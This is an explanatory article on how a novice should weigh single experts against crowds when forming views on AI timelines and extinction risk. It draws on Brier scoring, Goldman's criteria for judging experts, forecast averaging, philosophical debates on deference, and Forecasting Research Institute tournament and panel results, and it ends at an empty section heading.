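# Relying on a single expert's views about AI timelines and risk: overconfidence, Goodhart's law and deference cascades

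## AI timelines, risk estimates and what it means to defer

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is informally the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers, company heads, bloggers and professional forecasters publish both kinds of estimate, which spread during 2026 from specialist forums into newspapers and policy debates. Most people with a view on either question took much of it from someone else, often one prominent thinker. Whether this deference is reasonable depends on how well anyone can forecast AI progress and risk, and on how well an outsider can tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

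### What the numbers claim

A timeline is most informative when it gives a probability for each date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures make AGI as likely to come after 2034 as before it, and leave a one in four chance that it comes after 2045 or never. People tend to leave this out and repeat the median, 2034, as if it were the prediction. Alexander also estimates separately when AI will actually do even half of this work, and thinks there is an even chance that this happens more than ten years after AI becomes able to do it.

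Two people can agree about the technology and still give timelines that differ by years because they are dating different events. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several events people mean when they talk about timelines, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone being dead.

Forecasts in late 2026 vary widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than swap them for the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive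 by 2028*. Superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) give a much later median year, 2047, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI and assumes that it arrives this century, which they think is 80% likely.

Risk estimates differ even more. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50% (quoted in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a figure above 10% for the same period from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Harford also describes a project in which automated forecasting systems estimated the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030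 and under 5% by 2050.

Some headline figures concern disasters much smaller than the end of humanity. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) summarises an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic on current trends. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so the 10% figure is not a P(doom).

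### Scoring a forecast

Each of these figures is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. A forecaster is well calibrated when the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better.

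Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten. A forecaster who says 80% every morning has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each wet day and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each dry one, an average of 0.16. One who says 99% every morning does better on wet days but much worse on dry ones, averaging about 0.20. Calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who can tell the days apart, and says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one, averages 0.01.

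All of this requires many questions with known answers. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

Surviving a decade is only modest evidence for a lower estimate of extinction risk. Suppose Ann gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, Ben gives it 50%, and ten years later everyone is alive. Ann's Brier score of 0.01 is much better than Ben's 0.25. But survival was only 1.8 times as likely on Ann's view (90%) as on Ben's (50%), so somebody who began with no preference between the two views should now put about 64% on Ann's. And because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, anyone who does score them will find that the lower estimate did better.

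A timeline forecast can be checked only once, perhaps decades from now, and people will probably disagree about whether the system in question counts as AGI. Until then, forecasters can be tested on substitute questions. The project that Harford describes includes forecasts of smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which may tell us something about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when AI will complete software tasks of a given length, and those forecasts can be checked within a year or two. We still have to judge how well success on questions like these predicts accuracy about 2047 or about extinction.

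Some critics would disregard the extinction figures altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports these figures, and that their precision makes vague intuitions look more authoritative than they are. They accept numerical forecasting in general (Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels) but object to governments relying on these figures, because governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies. Their argument seems strong when applied to what a government can justify. It is less helpful to a student choosing a career, who will act on some estimate of the danger even if she never writes it down.

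### What counts as deferring

To defer is to adopt another person's view instead of, or in addition to, making one's own assessment. A person can defer fully by adopting an expert's estimate, or partially by moving their own estimate toward it.

People use "defer" to mean two things. They defer about what is true when they think someone else is better placed to know, and they defer to authority when a job or an agreement calls for it. An employee whose director has decided to plan for AGI by 2030 can carry out the plan faithfully while privately expecting AGI in 2045. Large projects need this kind of obedience, but problems arise when people lose track of the difference and start to believe a planning assumption.

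Learning from an argument is different from deferring. A reader who follows a forecaster's reasoning, checks the steps and ends up convinced no longer relies on the forecaster. One test is whether she would still have grounds for her view if the forecaster changed his mind without giving a reason. She mostly would if she had learned the argument, but not if she had deferred. Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, suggests that deference requires not knowing the "full story", which for him includes the reasoning behind other people's positions as well as one's own. He compares deferring to picking the winner of a sports competition instead of competing.

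Rice also distinguishes deference from epistemic modesty, which means moving your view toward the average view of the people around you, perhaps giving more weight to experts. A deferential person may follow one thinker and ignore everyone else, which is immodest because it relies heavily on her own ability to choose whom to follow.

A person's independent impression is what they believe based on the arguments and evidence alone, while their all-things-considered belief also takes into account what other people believe. Suppose a hospital statistician spends a month reading about AI progress and concludes that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. This is her independent impression, even if she found the arguments in other people's writing, as long as she gives no weight to the fact that those people believe the conclusion. She then considers that several better-informed forecasters say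 50%, trusts their judgement about as much as her own, and moves halfway, to roughly 33%. This is her all-things-considered belief, the number she would bet on and should normally use for decisions. When she shares an estimate, she should say which of the two it is, because a listener who has already heard from the same forecasters might otherwise count their views twice.

*Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the term to a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, where it was proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and the best-known proponent of the view that the risk is very high. The economist Robin Hanson later raised a difficulty with the distinction. Knowledge can be indirect to many degrees between checking something yourself and taking someone's word for it, and he asked on which side a fact from an encyclopedia belongs. AI forecasting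 is full of such cases. Lifland and colleagues, who study timelines professionally, name a single report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, as the biggest influence on their November revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecasters reasoned about that estimate themselves but relied on METR for the measurement.

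### Why a newcomer has to defer

Intelligent people still need to defer to those who know a subject better. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, describes coming to the subject late. He divides the debate into layers, starting with the arguments that occur to everyone at first, then the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he writes, his own reasons for not worrying came from the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, arguing mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects this was largely because he said little that Yudkowsky had not heard before.

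A beginner who wanted to rely on nobody would have to learn machine learning, audit the benchmarks, and model how computing power and algorithms turn into ability. The evidence would also change while she was doing this. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. A person who declines to follow any forecaster usually still defers, with less thought, by keeping whatever views she absorbed from friends and newspapers. The practical problem is therefore choosing whom to defer to and how much.

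### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001), where he asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other while remaining a novice. The novice has no opinions in the field firm enough to judge the experts by, but Goldman lists five sources of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

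Arguments give a novice limited help in judging experts, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check them. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, that is some sign of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that quickness and polish can mislead. This warning applies especially to AI. Much of the debate is in plain English, so a newcomer can follow it better than a dispute in particle physics. But someone who has argued about AI risk for many years will have an answer ready for anything in Gowers's bottom layer, and that fluency shows practice in debate, which is a different skill from knowing when AGI will come. Picking a random part of an expert's case and checking it thoroughly, as Rice suggests, is probably more useful than watching another debate.

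Agreement among experts carries weight only to the extent that they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman illustrates this with a guru and his slavish followers. AI forecasters read one another constantly, and Mowshowitz notes that many people reconsidered their timelines in response to the same METR report. Experts also disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, with each expert's own uncertainty making up the rest. This lack of consensus is not reassuring. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* includes a comparison to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode.

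Credentials look like the weakest of the five here. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established authorities certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Degrees and prizes in AI certify that someone can build or understand these systems, but no comparable body certifies skill at predicting where they will lead. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize and calls a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", but Harford quotes him adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hassabis, who also has a Nobel Prize, thought in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, and before the end of 2026 he was saying two to three. He may have been right to change his estimate, but his prize gives us little reason to prefer one over the other.

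An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But in AI, nearly everyone with inside knowledge has a stake. Company heads gain investment and attention from short timelines, and safety organisations depend on people taking the danger seriously. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments, economists and the public. Soares says he has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade, which is evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

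Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because time can turn an esoteric claim into one that anybody can check. In his example, ordinary people cannot predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day they can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. People will never be able to check extinction forecasts this way, and they cannot yet check forecasts about AGI.

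Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' short-range AI forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. On this evidence, the group with the clearest financial interest was more accurate than the group with the best general record. Two of Goldman's criteria, interests and track record, therefore conflict, which is a problem for simple rules about whom to trust.

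That verdict depends on what one counts as progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of fast progress fit benchmark results but not work inside the companies, where OpenAI's data from June to October showed the length of task its systems could reliably complete growing far more slowly than the influential projections implied. A novice who wants to use track records has to decide which measure matters, which is already a technical question. She also has to find the whole record, including the predictions that failed. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods did not work especially well but who prospered by heavily advertising the predictions that came true.

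Goldman hoped that once a few experts had been verified, the people they train or vouch for would inherit some of their credibility. That seems right for astronomy or medicine. But nobody has yet been verified as an expert on the arrival of AGI or on extinction, so when one respected forecaster recommends another, the recommendation rests on a reputation that hasn't been tested against outcomes.

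## Following one forecaster or averaging many

A novice who cannot tell which forecaster is best can average several forecasters' estimates instead. The average of many people's estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. Simple arithmetic shows why, and also when a single forecaster would do better.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2029, 2034 and 2051, and it arrives in 2036. They miss by 7, 2 and 15 years, so their squared errors are 49, 4 and 225, with a mean of 92.7. Their average forecast is 2038, which misses by 2 years and has a squared error of 4. The average does far better than the typical forecaster and as well as the best one, without anyone having to know beforehand who the best one is.

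The gain comes from the forecasters' disagreement. Their dates lie 9, 4 and 13 years from their own average. The squares of these distances are 81, 16 and 169, and their mean, 88.7, is the variance of the forecasts. Subtracting 88.7 from 92.7 leaves 4. The same relation holds for any set of forecasts and any true date:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

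Each forecaster's error is the difference between her forecast and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the group because differences from an average always add up to zero. The forecasters' mean squared error is therefore the variance of their forecasts plus the squared error of their average.

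A variance is never negative, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters' mean score. It can still do much worse than the best forecaster. If AGI arrived in 2030, the average would miss by eight years, while two of the three forecasters would miss by one and four years. If it arrived in 2060, all three would be too early and the average would miss by 22 years. Averaging only cancels errors in different directions, so an error that everyone shares remains.

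The relation also applies to probabilities and Brier scores. Averaging the probabilities that forecasters give for each date is usually better than averaging their median dates, because the medians leave out each forecaster's stated uncertainty.

### When one adviser is the better bet

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick give three conditions for choosing one adviser instead of averaging two. One adviser must be much more accurate than the other, the person must be able to tell which one it is, and both advisers must usually miss on the same side of the truth, so that averaging doesn't cancel their errors.

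How often she needs to pick the better adviser depends on the other two conditions. Suppose one adviser typically misses by 5 years and the other by 10, and their errors are unrelated. Their expected squared errors are 25 and 100, and that of their average is 31.25 (a quarter of the sum), a typical miss of 5.6 years. Following one adviser then beats averaging only if she picks the better one at least 92% of the time. If instead the two always miss in the same direction, with the worse adviser twice as far out, the average misses by 7.5 years when the better adviser misses by 5. By the same measure, she then needs to pick correctly only 59% of the time.

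Someone who knows how accurate each adviser is can do better still by weighting them accordingly. If their errors are unrelated, the best mixture gives 80% of the weight to the better adviser and 20% to the worse one, even though the worse one's typical error is twice as large. The expected squared error is then 20. The worse adviser should get no weight if he always misses in the same direction as the better one, and by more. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, recommend weights like these when the judges have established records and their accuracy stays stable. Forecasters of AGI have no such record on the event itself.

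A compromise between following one forecaster and averaging everyone is to average a select few. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick rank judges by some sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their last few estimates, and average the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, relying on one judge and averaging everyone each did well in some settings and badly in others, while the select crowd did well across a wide range. If errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging five people removes 80% of the expected squared error and averaging a hundred removes 99%, so the other 95 people add little and can easily make the average worse if they know less. The researchers also found that people dislike crowd averages and are drawn to experts, but are willing to use a select crowd.

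Fantasy football results also support choosing forecasters by their track records. Millions of people play the game by picking real players and scoring points based on how those players perform. Small crowds chosen on past results beat larger ones, and many participants would have improved their results by copying one person who had done well before. So following a single forecaster can be a good strategy when the same kind of question comes up every week and someone keeps score.

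A forecaster's value to a group also depends on what the others already believe. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen scored 1,233 judges on almost 200 current events by how much each improved the group's forecast. Weighting people by this contribution worked better than weighting everyone equally or by individual accuracy. Someone who is right when the crowd is wrong improves the group's forecast more than someone with an equally good record who always agrees with the crowd. This is a reason to listen to unusual thinkers about AI, but only a scored record can show which of them improve the forecast.

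### Should an authority's view replace your own?

Suppose the novice is sure she has found somebody who knows better. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that she should then stop weighing her own reasons. On this view, the fact that the authority believes something replaces her other reasons for or against it, instead of adding to them. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, along with his main argument for it, which uses the authority's track record:

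1. On some range of questions, the authority is right more often than I am.
2. If I adopt the authority's answer every time, I will be right exactly as often as the authority.
3. If I sometimes keep my own answer when we disagree, I will be right less often, because the authority wins most of our disagreements.
4. So if I want to be right, I should adopt the authority's answer every time and give my own reasons no weight.

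Suppose an authority gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a novice gets 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34, and the authority is right on 27 of those. A novice who always follows the authority gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in the half of the disagreements she feels most strongly about, she gets about 80, unless she tends to feel more strongly when she is right.

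Critics of full deference have looked for a better policy. Arnon Keren suggests suspending judgement in some disagreements, and Jennifer Lackey suggests deferring except where one is certain that the authority is wrong. Either policy makes the novice more accurate only if she can spot the authority's mistakes. If she can do that reliably, she is at least as accurate as the authority on those questions and had no reason to defer on them.

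The third premise is still too strong because it treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose the novice instead states a probability that the authority's answer is right. If she says 90% every time, her Brier score is 0.09. If she says 95% when her own first answer agreed with the authority's and 79% when it didn't, her score improves to 0.084, because her own opinion is weak evidence of whether the authority is right. The gain disappears if she formed her opinion from things the authority had already taken into account, since she would then be counting them twice. For example, a person who got her view of AGI from a forecaster's podcast learns nothing about whether he is right by noticing that she agrees with him.

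Someone who defers to an expert may know something he doesn't. The philosopher Adam Elga proposes that she should then believe what the expert would believe if he had her evidence as well. For example, an engineer who knows that a major chip factory will open two years late should ask how the forecaster she follows would respond to the news. She might guess wrong, because a delay that looks decisive to her may matter little in his model, so it is best to tell him and see whether he changes his forecast.

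The best-known objection to full deference is that it requires blind trust. Suppose a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Lackey argues that if the doctor's belief replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient has no basis for recognising that the advice is absurd. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. He may be 99% sure that she knows more than he does about medicine, but 99.9999% sure that he shouldn't take 4,000 pills an hour, so he should give up the weaker belief. The reply seems right, and it shows that a person's own view of the answer must count for something when she decides whom to trust. But it gives little protection to someone reading about AI, because hardly any novice has a view about AGI by 2030, or about extinction, nearly as firm as the patient's view about the pills.

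Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, discusses a similar case from his critics Simpson and Handfield. A doomsday cult leader predicts the end of the world, the date passes, and he makes up an explanation. The critics think his followers should notice this and stop believing him. Levy agrees that people should defer critically, but he rejects the rule that they should heavily discount an expert whenever his explanations look invented after the fact. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of exactly this, pointing to the change from "global warming" to "climate change". Levy says that a layperson who thinks she has caught an expert out is usually mistaken, and that she should never reach that verdict without help from other experts. This is good advice about climate science, where the other experts largely agree, but in AI forecasting she will find some experts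 who confirm her suspicion and others who reject it, whichever forecaster she asks about.

A novice who is unsure whether an authority knows better than she does can defer partially by taking a weighted average of their credences. The authority's credence is weighted by her probability that the authority knows better, and her own credence gets the remaining weight. The hospital statistician whose independent impression was 15% would end up at 43% if she were 80% sure that a forecaster who says 50% knows better than she does. If three forecasters all clearly know more than she does and each seems equally likely to be the best, the same reasoning gives each a third of the weight, which is a simple average. She would therefore defer fully to one forecaster only if she were certain that this forecaster was the best.

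### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

In 2017 two writers disagreed about whether people should generally defer to expert consensus. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, argues in his essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* that people should adopt the view experts generally hold, even when they find their own arguments more convincing. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have told each other everything they know about whether a certain tree is an oak. Adam is still 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, because his only reason to favour 80% is that it is his own estimate, which isn't evidence about the tree.

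People who resist this conclusion often say that the experts are biased or have overlooked a crucial argument. Lewis answers that cranks say the same, and that an argument strong enough to settle a question should persuade experts once they hear it. He still lets people think for themselves, so Adam can keep reporting 80% as his own impression and arguing for it, as long as he bets at 60%.

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that how far to trust a consensus depends on whether anybody gains by correcting it. An investor who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading it, which moves the price towards the right value, so an amateur should rarely expect to beat the stock market. An economist who spots an error in a central bank's policy gains very little, and the error can last for years. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who said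 that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and the economy improved when the bank changed course. He also describes treating his wife's winter depression, which standard light boxes hadn't helped, by filling their home with far more light bulbs. This worked, and he could find no study of the method.

Yudkowsky had answered the argument from symmetry in an earlier essay, *The Modesty Argument*. He argued that people who are awake can know that they are awake, even though dreamers don't know that they are dreaming. In the same way, a careful reasoner can know that she is reasoning carefully, even though a crank would say the same about himself. That seems possible, but people who feel sure of their reasoning are often wrong. Yudkowsky himself recommends betting on questions whose answers will become known, to learn how good one's judgement is.

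His two examples are weaker evidence than a scored list of bets, because he picked them after they had worked. In the Japanese case he also deferred to experts, by choosing between economists who disagreed. So he and Lewis disagree mainly about how large the gap between experts is and how well an outsider can identify the better one, which is one of Soll and Larrick's conditions. If original insight is as rare and concentrated as the AI researcher Richard Ngo believes, the gap may be very large.

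Lewis's advice also becomes harder to apply when people disagree about who the experts are. Someone who wants to be modest about AI could follow machine-learning professors, employees of AI companies, full-time safety researchers or superforecasters. These groups give different answers, and she has to use her own judgement to choose among them or weight them.

### The persuasion tournament

Asking such groups to forecast together and debate their forecasts might show which of them to trust. But in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) thought that ordinary forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for extinction risks, because accuracy takes so long to show and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered rewards for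 accurate forecasts and also for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, working alone at first and then in teams.

The experts and superforecasters ended the tournament far apart. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger tells Luisa Rodriguez that the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their forecasts were 20% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the tournament's full report gives medians of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts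 of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts.

By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

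| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts were clearly more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, with experts expecting almost twice as much as superforecasters. In both fields, experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did, which was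 right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency of experts to expect a lot from their own field.

Across the tournament as a whole, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But it was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends, and it couldn't correct the AI forecasts, because most participants had erred in the same direction.

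For extinction risk, the institute's most useful result is that participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. So far, that accuracy gives a novice almost no help in choosing between an expert's estimate of 3% and a superforecaster's 0.38%.

### Why more discussion did not close the gap

To test whether shallow discussion explained the lack of agreement, the institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI, who each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger gives the two groups' initial estimates of the risk by 2100 as about 25% and 0.1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the institute, reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.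 Karger thinks that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring the two sides closer. They estimated that the best single question would narrow their original gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one. Both groups gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. A large part of their dispute is therefore about when the danger comes, which people leave out when they quote the sceptics' 0.12% as a sign that AI is safe.

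Averaging two camps like these gives a number that hardly anyone in either camp believes. The result also depends heavily on the formula, so a novice who averages to avoid taking sides still favours one side by choosing a formula. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), which some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%. The difference could decide whether a government reorganises its whole policy on AI.

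### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It asks many questions that resolve early, so it can test a crowd's AI forecasts much sooner than the tournament could. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

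In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, about five years earlier than forecast. The forecast was badly wrong, but the leap in ability was smaller than the scores suggest. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

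By the following spring the panel expected faster progress, but AI almost caught up with its forecasts again. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's year-end forecast and came close to the other two.

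The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' mean rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters also no longer always expect less from AI than experts do. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

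The panel's experts also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expect 10% or less. Profession explains little of this disagreement. When the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. A novice who trusted only the computer scientists would therefore get nearly the same forecasts as one who trusted only the economists.

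Some of the panel's forecasts are about a different question from the one readers have in mind. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched reality. Their answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of the scenario happening by 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick the scenario would give the same answer as someone who is guessing, so the figure isn't a probability that rapid progress will happen. Readers noticed the problem and the institute corrected its wording. The panel's AGI forecasts need similar care, because they are about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median is 2050, on the same assumption as the superforecasters' 2047, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065.

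### Larsen's case against superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2026 that superforecasters' opinions about AI and its risks should hardly change anybody's mind. He gives four reasons that could justify deferring to someone and argues that none applies to superforecasters.

One reason to follow a single forecaster is their good record in the field in question, since people who judge one field well often hold strange views about another. Larsen points out that superforecasters have repeatedly and heavily underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. He adds that the leading entrants he recognised in an open contest on AI forecasts for 2025 were specialists in AI risk.

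Another reason to trust an expert is that their field may filter out people who get things wrong. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about her own subject without following the proof, because mathematicians can check each other's work and wouldn't have rewarded her for errors. He thinks superforecasters go through a much weaker filter, and that passing it is no better a reason to trust someone about AI than a perfect score on a school entrance exam.

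It can also make sense to defer to people whose arguments keep turning out to be correct, or who are honest and clearly much more intelligent than oneself. The superforecasters Larsen has talked to seemed sensible but knew little about AI. They mostly argued from base rates, such as how rarely new technologies have caused extinctions. Larsen thinks this is the wrong comparison because very capable AI would be more like the arrival of a new, smarter species.

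Several people who replied agreed with him. One, who had worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, said that professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments for extinction risk and had no interest in learning them. Another guessed that perhaps 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time. Superforecasters' written views are at least easy to inspect, since 17 have published reviews of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known report on AI risk. The study with 22 participants also gives some evidence against the charge of ignorance, because its sceptics learned the arguments and hardly changed their views.

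The most substantial reply defended superforecasters as a starting point. It argued that how AI turns out depends on regulation and how quickly businesses adopt it, as well as on technical progress, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. When nobody can check who is right in a field, it argued, this counts against confident specialists as much as against generalists. The reply also accused Larsen of circular reasoning, because he used his own view of AI to decide which arguments are good, then dismissed people who disagreed on that basis. Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs, but denied that this is circular. He thinks one proper reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments, as judged by the person deciding whether to defer, and he finds that superforecasters don't. He added that this part of his case addressed only that reason for deferring.

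The same critic agreed that superforecasters' mistakes on benchmarks should shift trust towards the specialists who did better, and asked someone to work out how far. The tournament's numbers allow a rough answer. On the four AI results, the experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and Larsen would be nearly right. But they are not independent, because all four came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they amount to a single test, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. A reader who began by trusting the two groups equally should then give the superforecasters between a fifth and a third of the weight.

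That calculation is about the speed of AI progress, which the superforecasters misjudged in the same direction as the experts, but by more. A weaker adviser adds least in this situation, so Larsen's advice to give the superforecasters very little weight on timelines is defensible, though their recent revisions make it less so. The case for discounting them on extinction is much weaker, because a poor record on benchmarks has so far been almost no guide to who is right about long-term risk. The remaining reason is Larsen's judgement that their arguments are bad, and a novice who accepts that without examining the arguments is deferring to him.

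## Overconfidence among prominent forecasters

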